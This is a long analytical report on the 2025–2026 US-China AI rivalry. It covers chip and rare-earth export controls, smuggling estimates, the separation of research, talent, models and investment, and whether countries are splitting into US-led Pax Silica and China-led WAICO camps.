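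The United States gave way in July 2025, when it lifted its software restriction in exchange for magnets. Both sides retreated at Busan, but China did better on export controls. It kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April, while the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and then loosened its policy on the H200. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down.

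In November 2026 the United States escalated and China held back, but Beijing conceded nothing and kept its threat in place. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while the United States made up its mind. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch". Waiting also did China little harm, because the effect of the American rule depends on how strictly officials enforce it.

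Mutual dependence is probably the main reason neither contest escalated out of control. American manufacturers can't quickly replace Chinese minerals, and Chinese AI companies can't quickly replace American chips. The Asia Society calls the result a "two-way leverage contest". Suspending measures for fixed periods also helped, because it let both governments stop without admitting the measures had been wrong.

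Personal and domestic politics mattered too. Xi wants calm relations before the 2027 party congress. Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and the company did so within days. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believed in selling them technology. The Straits Times found no evidence that Huang's return led China to extend the mineral truce, and Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension earlier. If the peace depends heavily on the two presidents, it is less secure than one that depends on supply chains, because a new Congress or president could end it.

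So far, economic coercion has left both governments with more controls in force than they had at the start of 2025, but it has not led to the uncontrolled escalation that "brinkmanship" suggests. The truce suspended some of the newest restrictions and left the older ones in place.

### Have the chip controls backfired?

Critics say the American controls pushed China to build the industry they were meant to hold back. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls gained time but promoted a parallel Chinese system, free of Western influence. Chinese firms have taken much of their home market for AI chips from Nvidia, although Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the 2022 controls.

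Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 even after the United States had allowed them again, so lifting the controls now probably would not bring the old market back. However, the controls themselves may be why Beijing does not want to rely on American suppliers.

Chinese chipmakers' best products are still weaker than American ones, despite their larger share of the home market. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR was still behind the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. McGuire (2025) had told Congress a few months earlier that the best American chips were five times better than China's best, and that manufacturers were making far more of the American chips.

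China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and it has the electricity to run them. But if each chip is a fifth as powerful, matching an American data centre takes five times as many, and China is short of production capacity. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, reported a monthly capacity of about 1.12 million wafers at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. Tao rightly presents this as progress, but the increase is only about 10%, and the figure covers many kinds of chips, most of them much simpler than AI processors. An industry expert Tao interviewed still named the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as a bottleneck.

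The controls mostly affect the training of frontier models and do less to limit inference. Chinese analysts told Global Times that chips from Huawei and another Chinese firm, Cambricon, can already handle many inference tasks, and developers can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. The controls therefore do less damage to Beijing's plans to use AI across the economy.

Smuggling has also weakened the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million chips. Part of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing 75 times the value of Taiwanese servers that Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records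 where it was first shipped, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures.

That difference alone doesn't prove smuggling, because ordinary servers also travel through third countries. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

Smuggling shows that buyers can evade the controls, but it is also evidence that China still needs American chips. Buyers would hardly take legal risks for Nvidia hardware, or spend $2.4 billion in a quarter on licensed versions, if Huawei's chips were as good and as easy to get. Chinese officials have also reportedly pressed Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that those controls are hurting China.

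Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that US export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. An issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, explains that the value of a delay depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If the most important advances come within a few years, limiting China's compute until then could matter a great deal. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips, and the United States will have lost years of sales. Dylan Patel, one of the analysts behind the smuggling estimate, has argued that unless AI changes something important in the short term, China wins in the long term because of the restrictions.

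China's mineral controls have the same weakness, because every shortage gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries. Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that the American chip controls will outlast China's rare-earth controls. One reason to agree is that rare-earth refining is established chemistry, which other countries could master if they accepted the cost and pollution. The best chips, by contrast, improve every year, so a country that copies today's will be behind when it finishes. But new refineries take years to build, so China's leverage is unlikely to disappear before the current truce ends.

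### After 10 January 2027

Rhodium Group, a research firm, compared two policies that the United States might follow next. Under the first, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the second, his administration and Congress enforce the remote-access rule, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. For each, Rhodium estimated how many times larger the compute installed in the United States would be than the compute available to Chinese firms:

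| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, the second scenario's gap in 2027 would be about sixfold, and it is plausible that strict enforcement would double it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. If China lost all of that, it would have about 60% of its expected compute, and a sixfold gap would become tenfold. Ending the H200 licences could account for the rest of the increase.

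The table can also be used to test the backfire argument. If the critics are completely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly and that deals would have kept it slow, the gap in 2030 is five times under either policy. On these estimates, even a severe backfire would do no more than cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, and China would have had much less compute for several years before then. But the comparison leaves out Nvidia's lost sales, Chinese retaliation and any increase in hostility. It also counts rented compute as China's, although the United States could cut it off in a crisis.

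Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely pursue a mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence within the White House will keep it from committing to either. Signals since the Shenzhen summit have been similarly mixed. Huang is back at Nvidia, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, due to finish around the end of the year, could also lead to new tariffs.

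Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. If they don't extend the truce there or soon afterwards, the suspensions will begin to lapse on 10 January, and the gallium ban will return on 27 January. Data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February to obtain American licences. Beijing will therefore have to decide whether to let the ban return three weeks before it sees how strictly the United States enforces its new rule.

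## How far have the American and Chinese AI sectors separated?

Graylin and Triolo expected competition to isolate the American and Chinese AI sectors from each other. Both governments have restricted trade in chips and minerals, but the two sectors also share research, people, models and money. These ties have weakened at very different speeds.

### Joint research

The number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors grew for decades, but more slowly than the growth of AI research in the two countries would suggest. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) found this in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, which analyses almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They estimated how many joint papers two countries would write if each kept its total amount of foreign collaboration but found its partners at random. They then measured how far the actual number was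 above or below this estimate, in standard deviations of the random results.

Suppose joint papers tripled from 100 to 300 while the expected number rose from 120 to 600, with standard deviations of 10 and 50. The score would fall from −2 to −6. The two countries would be writing more papers together but collaborating less relative to their work with other partners.

The United States and China have been drifting apart since the 2000s, as measured by how often their researchers write papers together and cite each other's work. The rivalry over frontier models began much later, so it can't have started this trend.

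Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2025 with 1.4 million papers from another database, Web of Science. They describe 2017 to 2021 as the peak of collaboration and 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation". By their count, joint US-China work on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

Even so, the US and China collaborate more at the main AI conferences than any other pair of countries. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 of these conferences and finds that US-China work made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration between 2020 and 2024. In machine learning, the subfield closest to frontier models, the share was only about 8%. The paper suggests that worsening relations explain the lower share but doesn't test this. It may also be lower because companies have built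 their own research teams and now write fewer machine-learning papers with universities.

A mistake by NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, damaged its relations with China in 2026. On 23 March its handbook linked to a broad US sanctions database, which appeared to bar researchers at companies such as Huawei and SenseTime from submitting papers. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding researchers to attend and accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* reported. NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. It had meant to exclude only people on a much narrower list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it blamed miscommunication with its lawyers, according to The Transmitter. The Chinese association still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing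 scientists' work. One researcher told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared harming their careers.

American legislators have proposed much broader limits. A bill introduced in May 2026 would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and people. According to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the ban would cover joint papers, shared data and joint supervision of students.

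### Where the researchers are

Graylin and Triolo put China's share of the world's top AI researchers at 47%. That matches a count by MacroPolo, an American think tank, of where authors at the NeurIPS 2022 conference took their first degrees. The count uses first degrees as a stand-in for origin, so it doesn't show where people were born or where they work now.

Damien Ma, who ran MacroPolo, updated the research with Binyi Yang in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), which covers 10,280 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The table combines MacroPolo's 47% with figures from two reports on the Carnegie study: The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

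| Top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 47% | Nearly 60% |
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Share of the China-educated who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Multiplying the first row by the last gives about 27% for 2022 and 41% for 2025, almost exactly the shares who work in China. So hardly any leading researchers in China took their first degree elsewhere. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) similarly reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher in China had moved in the opposite direction, even though Beijing offers a new visa for scientists and generous grants.

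In the same figures, China-educated researchers working abroad made up about 20% of the world total in 2022 and between 18% and 19% in 2025. China has gained mainly by training more people and keeping more of them. If Chinese researchers had left American laboratories in large numbers, their share abroad would probably have fallen much further.

These counts depend heavily on who attends NeurIPS. A separate analysis by The Economist, also described by 凤凰网, found that 51% of the 2025 authors had started in China. American companies publish less of their best work than they used to, so a count of authors probably misses some of their staff. If Chinese researchers stay away from NeurIPS in 2026, the next count could show China losing talent even if nobody has moved.

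American policy has made it harder for Chinese students and skilled workers to come to the United States. The Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers in 2025, and an order from Trump's first term still limits the entry of some Chinese graduate students. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily. A professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that the school now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two best-known universities.

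Net arrivals of AI authors and inventors in the United States have also fallen, by 92% between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The data exclude talent in China, so the fall can't be evidence of a split between the two countries.

China also restricts movement. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Such advice matters less to China's AI industry than it once would have. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Stanford and Hoover Institution study that found China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad.

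### Closed models and distillation

The main American AI services are closed to users in China. OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China through its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Beijing also blocks ChatGPT and requires public AI services to register with the authorities, and both measures were in place by then.

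American limits on Chinese models have been narrower. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices, but the bans did not apply to companies or private citizens.

Chinese developers can still learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies object that distillation breaks their terms of service and lets rivals cheaply copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Critics often reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

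If each of the 16 million distilled answers had roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would contain about 16 billion in total. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many, so distilled answers can't replace the bulk of a model's training. They can still be valuable, because a small number of good examples can teach a model how to write code or work through a hard problem. This fits Chan's view that distillation helps only up to a point.

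Companies also have trouble telling distillation from heavy ordinary use. To stop distillation, they would have to check customers' identities much more closely, which would also shut out more Chinese users with legitimate purposes.

### Money

The United States has restricted private investment in Chinese AI start-ups. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 banned Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and required them to report investments in developers of models trained with more than 10²³. The rule exempted publicly traded shares.

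The ban's threshold was fairly high for Chinese companies at the time. A standard estimate of training compute is six calculations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. This threshold alone would not have stopped an American from investing in the developer of such a model and reporting the deal to the Treasury afterwards. But the rule probably deterred some legal investments, since a promising start-up would expect to exceed the threshold with its next model.

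China's clearest move came in late April 2026, when its main planning agency blocked Meta from buying Manus. This company makes AI agents, and its engineers had written the early code in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In a commentary on the case, Zhang (2026), who also led the Web of Science study, reports that officials used three sets of rules:

- security screening of foreign investment
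- controls on technology exports
- restrictions on sending data abroad

Chinese authorities reportedly decided that some of Manus's abilities were "key technology" that could not leave China without approval. Until then, a Chinese founder could hope to move to Singapore, raise American money and sell the start-up to an American company. Zhang reads the decision as a warning that this route is closing. It is a single case, but other founders and their investors will consider it before moving a start-up abroad.

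### What still connects the two sectors

Open-weight models are the strongest remaining link. Once DeepSeek or Moonshot AI publishes a model's weights, an American company can run the model on its own computers without sending data to China or dealing with the developer. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The two sectors also share some software. Tao notes that one of the open-source projects supporting DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei chips is vLLM Ascend. It is a version of vLLM, a program that began at the University of California, Berkeley.

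Published research also connects the two sectors. According to Stanford HAI, researchers in the United States contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, and researchers in China contributed to 41. Researchers in either country who ignored the other's work would therefore miss many of the best-known results. American patent filings often cite Chinese AI patents, but Chinese filings cite American ones much less.

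Chinese researchers also work in the American AI sector. According to a leaked list that 凤凰网 cites, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The Economist found that 15% of the people who contributed to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Kaiming He worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing when he and his colleagues published ResNet, a method for training very deep neural networks that nearly all generative AI models now build on. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

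### How much of the separation is due to AI?

Joint US-China papers on AI first declined just as the pandemic stopped most travel. An early analysis from Stanford HAI found that they had fallen slightly from their 2019 peak, but so had joint papers between the United States, Canada and Europe.

A study of all the sciences up to 2023, reported in Scientific American, found that China's work with other countries declined after the pandemic, mainly because of fewer partnerships with Americans. The pandemic is a poor explanation for this decline, because Britain, Germany and the United States were expanding their research with other countries at the same time (Chuang, 2026, *China's research ties weaken*).

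Fear of espionage began to affect joint research before the pandemic. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying that came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, joint research began to decline that year. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, but Congress has considered reviving it. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real" and that colleagues hesitate even to give talks at Chinese universities.

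Investigations of this kind affected many sciences, some of them before AI. Joint US-China research across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, but joint research on AI did not seem to be declining, according to ETO, a data project at Georgetown University. This conflicts with the finding that joint AI work peaked in 2019, perhaps because the databases define an AI paper differently. Neither finding suggests that competition over AI caused the original break. That competition is a more plausible cause of the split after 2022, especially in machine learning, but no one has clearly separated its effect from that of the wider hostility.

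The effect of AI rivalry is much clearer for money and models. The Treasury wrote its limits specifically for AI models, Anthropic's ban explicitly covers Chinese ownership, and Chinese officials blocked the sale of Manus because of what Manus's agents could do. The wider trade conflict may have influenced the timing of that decision, which came weeks before Trump and Xi met in Beijing.

Chinese users can no longer legally access the leading American models, and American investors have lost most of their ability to fund or buy leading Chinese start-ups. Joint research has declined, and fewer Chinese students are going to the United States. The two sectors still share open-weight models and published research, and many Chinese researchers still work in American laboratories. But Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights at any time, and the number of Chinese researchers in American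 laboratories will shrink over time if fewer students arrive to replace those who leave.

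## Are other countries being pushed into two camps?

The American and Chinese AI sectors can separate without dividing other countries, because a third country can buy chips from one and download models from the other. Polarisation, the sorting of other countries into an American and a Chinese camp, would have three signs. Countries would use one side's technology and exclude the other's. They would join one side's organisations and adopt its rules. And a country that dealt with both sides would be penalised, for example by losing access to chips.

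### What Washington offers

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology. Each package comes from a consortium of companies and combines chips and data-centre equipment with models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or education. A government that buys only American chips can run Chinese models on them, but one that buys a whole package would have to replace several things at once to switch supplier.

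By July 2026 the US government had received 78 applications to join its AI export programme, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, which get priority in export reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI since September.) But companies could not apply for help with particular foreign deals until 30 November, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), so the programme has had no time to change which AI other countries use.

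The AI exports program may not have much effect later either. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. Such deals would earn American companies money without moving any country closer to Washington.

The United States also leads Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By August 2026 the group had 26 countries, including India, Germany, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Union as a separate member.

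Members commit to little because the declaration is not binding. At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, the US government announced $50 million in foreign assistance, a training programme with Stanford University, and Pax Pass, a platform to help AI goods move between members. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), another IANS report, also describes a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which favours growth over restrictions. By then, 35 countries supported the US-led effort, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026).

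In November ten Pax Silica members, including India and the United States, signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. It creates five working groups on protecting technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about how Washington will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund, which would cover only a tiny part of the cost of one advanced chip plant.

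Joining Pax Silica doesn't mean adopting American views on regulation. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration even though its own AI Act is far stricter than US federal law. A month earlier, in May 2026, it had ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

### What Beijing offers

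China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the United States published its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan, which is not binding, calls for shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common safety standards and help for poorer countries, with a central role for the United Nations.

At the same Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). No country formally joined for a year. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon followed. Of the 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa.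 According to a Chinese estimate, the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but more than a third of those people live in China.

WAICO's stated priorities are training and joint research, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. Any state can join. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a newsletter post relaying a Foreign Ministry briefing, put the number of founding members at 38 by November. China had just ratified the agreement and said it was taking the lead in doing so, which suggests the organisation has barely begun its work.

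Poorer members hope for skills and technology they can't produce alone. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes the Ethiopian technology ministry on its "growing commitment" to AI and technology cooperation. In July, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if every place went to a WAICO member, each country would get an average of fewer than 30 a year.

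WAICO could matter more if it starts to set standards. In *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, Hao (2026) thinks it could lower the cost of adopting AI in Asia if it supports compatible standards. Incompatible standards would raise that cost and make it harder to use both sides' products. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards by default.

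China's open-weight models have spread abroad much faster than its organisation has. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing company Hugging Face estimated that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model hundreds of times while another may serve millions of users from a single copy.

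Where people use the models is more relevant to polarisation. In January 2026, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, three countries that later joined WAICO. But the main American AI services don't operate there, so DeepSeek's success owes a lot to their absence. Elsewhere, an open-weight model is unlikely to draw a country into a camp, because it is free to download, runs on American chips and is easy to replace with another model.

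Some governments have restricted Chinese AI. In early 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices and Italy's data-protection authority blocked its app. Neither measure bans Chinese models in general, and companies in both countries can still run DeepSeek's weights on their own computers.

### Penalties for dealing with both sides

In August 2026 Washington came closest to telling other countries to choose a camp, when a draft American letter warned the 35 signatories of Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement that they could not also join China's framework (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026). Signatories that did so would be excluded from the American-led coalition, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026).

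Kazakhstan had already done what the letter would forbid, signing the Pax Silica declaration in late June and WAICO's agreement three weeks later. At the Shanghai launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In September, Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups.

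Exclusion from Pax Silica would be a mild punishment because the group offers little so far. Losing access to advanced chips would hurt far more. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced licences for five countries in its November 2026 chip rule. In the same rule, it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and sanctions on their companies.

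If the United States were using this rule to sort countries into camps, it would fall on China's partners and spare its own. But the list of five doesn't follow that pattern:

| Country that now needs chip licences | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Invited |
| Thailand | No | No |

Singapore was put on the list even though it was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, while WAICO members such as Kenya and South Africa were not. The rule penalises countries through which chips may reach China, whatever organisations they belong to, so leaving WAICO would not remove a country's need for the licences.

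China says it opposes forcing countries to take sides. It gives up little by saying so, because Beijing can more easily win over America's partners if they are free to work with both powers. China has also tried to control what third countries do, notably through the rare-earth rules it announced in October 2025 and later suspended.

### What four countries gave up

Qatar has made one of the clearest deals with Washington. On 23 November 2026, the United States agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all 300,000 would draw about 450 megawatts.

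In return, Qatar accepted controls on who can enter the sites or use the chips remotely, and checks on customers' identities. American officials will monitor compliance. The chip rule issued a week earlier also bars Qatari data centres from renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies without an American licence. But the announcement of the deal doesn't mention any promise by Qatar to avoid Chinese models or other Chinese technology.

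The United Arab Emirates gave up more. In 2023 its leading AI company, G42, began to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments to satisfy American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following year. But in September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Even after giving up Chinese hardware, the Emirates still used Chinese software, which it could download without a contract or a supplier.

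In July 2026, Washington loosened chip restrictions on the Emirates after the country's support in the war with Iran, according to a headline carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If the two were linked, the Emirates' access to chips depended on its military alignment as well as its AI policy.

Malaysia has yielded to the US on hardware while working with China on almost everything else. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors, then withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, after US officials noticed. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. A year later, it became a founding member of WAICO.

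The November rule still applies to Malaysia despite these concessions. It exempts companies with American headquarters from the new country licences if they report what they ship, so Microsoft or Google can keep filling data centres in Malaysia while a local rival has to apply for a licence. Malaysia can remain a large host for AI without choosing between China and the United States, but American companies may own more of the industry.

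Singapore uses both American and Chinese technology, and its government openly wants to. Its data centres run on American chips, and in late 2025 its national AI programme built a version of Sea-Lion, a language model for Southeast Asia, on Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026 the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, told parliament that China had invited Singapore to join WAICO and that the government would consider it alongside its wider relations with China and others. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) adds that ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian states, has no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica.

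Teo's concern is partly practical, because differing national AI standards would make it harder for Singapore's companies to operate. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thinks joining WAICO could give Singapore more say over standards, provided the organisation has real substance and independence. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School sees membership as a way for Singapore to get technology it can't develop alone and to depend less on the United States. But other analysts fear that joining could provoke American technology sanctions, according to yam News' *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026).

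### Do middle powers gain from the rivalry?

Middle powers, countries with enough weight to influence AI technology or rules, may do better by dealing with both the US and China than by choosing one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that American technology alone is worth 10 to a country, Chinese technology alone is worth 6, and the two together are worth 13 rather than 16 because they overlap. If the country uses both, it runs a risk *q* that Washington will cut it off and leave it with only the Chinese technology. Using both is then worth 13(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 13 − 7*q*, on average. This is more than the 10 from American technology alone as long as *q* is below about 43%.

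Now suppose China improves its offer by 2, so that Chinese technology alone is worth 8 and both together are worth 15. Using both is better until *q* reaches about 71%. Washington must then make its threat much more believable or improve its own offer. The country has gained bargaining power even if it never buys more from China.

How much a country gains from the rivalry depends on what it needs. Qatar and the Emirates want hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. China is short of these itself and can't offer a comparable supply, so the two states would find it hard to defy an American threat to withhold chips. They can still bargain with money, cheap energy and military cooperation, but a country with none of these would find it much harder to win chips from Washington. Ethiopia has less use for a huge data centre, so cheap models and training are worth relatively more to it, and American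 chip policy gives it less reason to stay away from China.

Most countries have not formally chosen one side. WAICO had 37 members in August and Pax Silica had 26. Kazakhstan belonged to both, so 62 of the UN's 193 members had joined at least one group. About two-thirds had joined neither, or 58% if every EU country counts as a Pax Silica member. Not all of these countries have refused to join, since many have small AI industries and may never have faced the choice.

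Governments that do join one side's group often work with the other side too. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of WAICO and also of the Global Partnership on AI, which includes the United States and most of its allies. Georgia joined WAICO after signing the Council of Europe's AI treaty. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia joined China in voting in favour.

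That vote was about a panel of experts, so it is weaker evidence than surveys of whose chips a country will buy, though surveys are only slightly better. In a 2024 survey of Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people by Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, fewer than one in ten thought ASEAN had to choose between the two powers. Far more wanted it to become strong and united enough to resist pressure from both. The question covered the whole rivalry and came before the recent American demands, but the answers fit what Singapore and Malaysia have done since.

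### Is this like the Cold War?

Trade is the biggest difference from the Cold War. The Soviet Union rarely accounted for much more than 1% of American trade, whereas China accounted for about 11% of American trade in goods in 2024. Each Cold War camp could cut off the other with little economic harm to itself. Today, a country would struggle to get rare-earth magnets without China or to train a frontier model without the United States.

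The groups are also much weaker than the Cold War alliances. NATO and the Warsaw Pact bound their members to defend one another, and the Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia when their governments moved away from Soviet policy. Pax Silica's declaration is not binding. WAICO's members signed an international agreement, but it is about cooperation and training.

Chips are the exception. From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on strategic exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Today's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment work in much the same way, and Washington again needs the cooperation of countries including Japan and the Netherlands. The November rule goes further by covering who may use American chips remotely once they are in a third country.

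The evidence therefore suggests that countries belong to overlapping groups, but are divided much more sharply over advanced chips. Countries that want these chips in large numbers have to accept American conditions, but they can still use Chinese models, trade with China and usually belong to Chinese-led organisations. This could change if Washington enforced the exclusion in its draft letter and applied it to chip licences as well as to Pax Silica membership. Kazakhstan would be the first test, and Singapore would be a more important one if it joined WAICO.

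Even during the Cold War, countries could deal with both sides, and American attempts to punish them for it sometimes backfired. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help Egypt build the Aswan High Dam, partly because Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union financed the dam instead and gained influence in Egypt for more than a decade. If the United States withdrew an offer of AI support today, China would find it harder to replace advanced chips, but it could easily replace models, training or cheap loans.

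## Which benefits of AI could the rivalry destroy, and which does it create?

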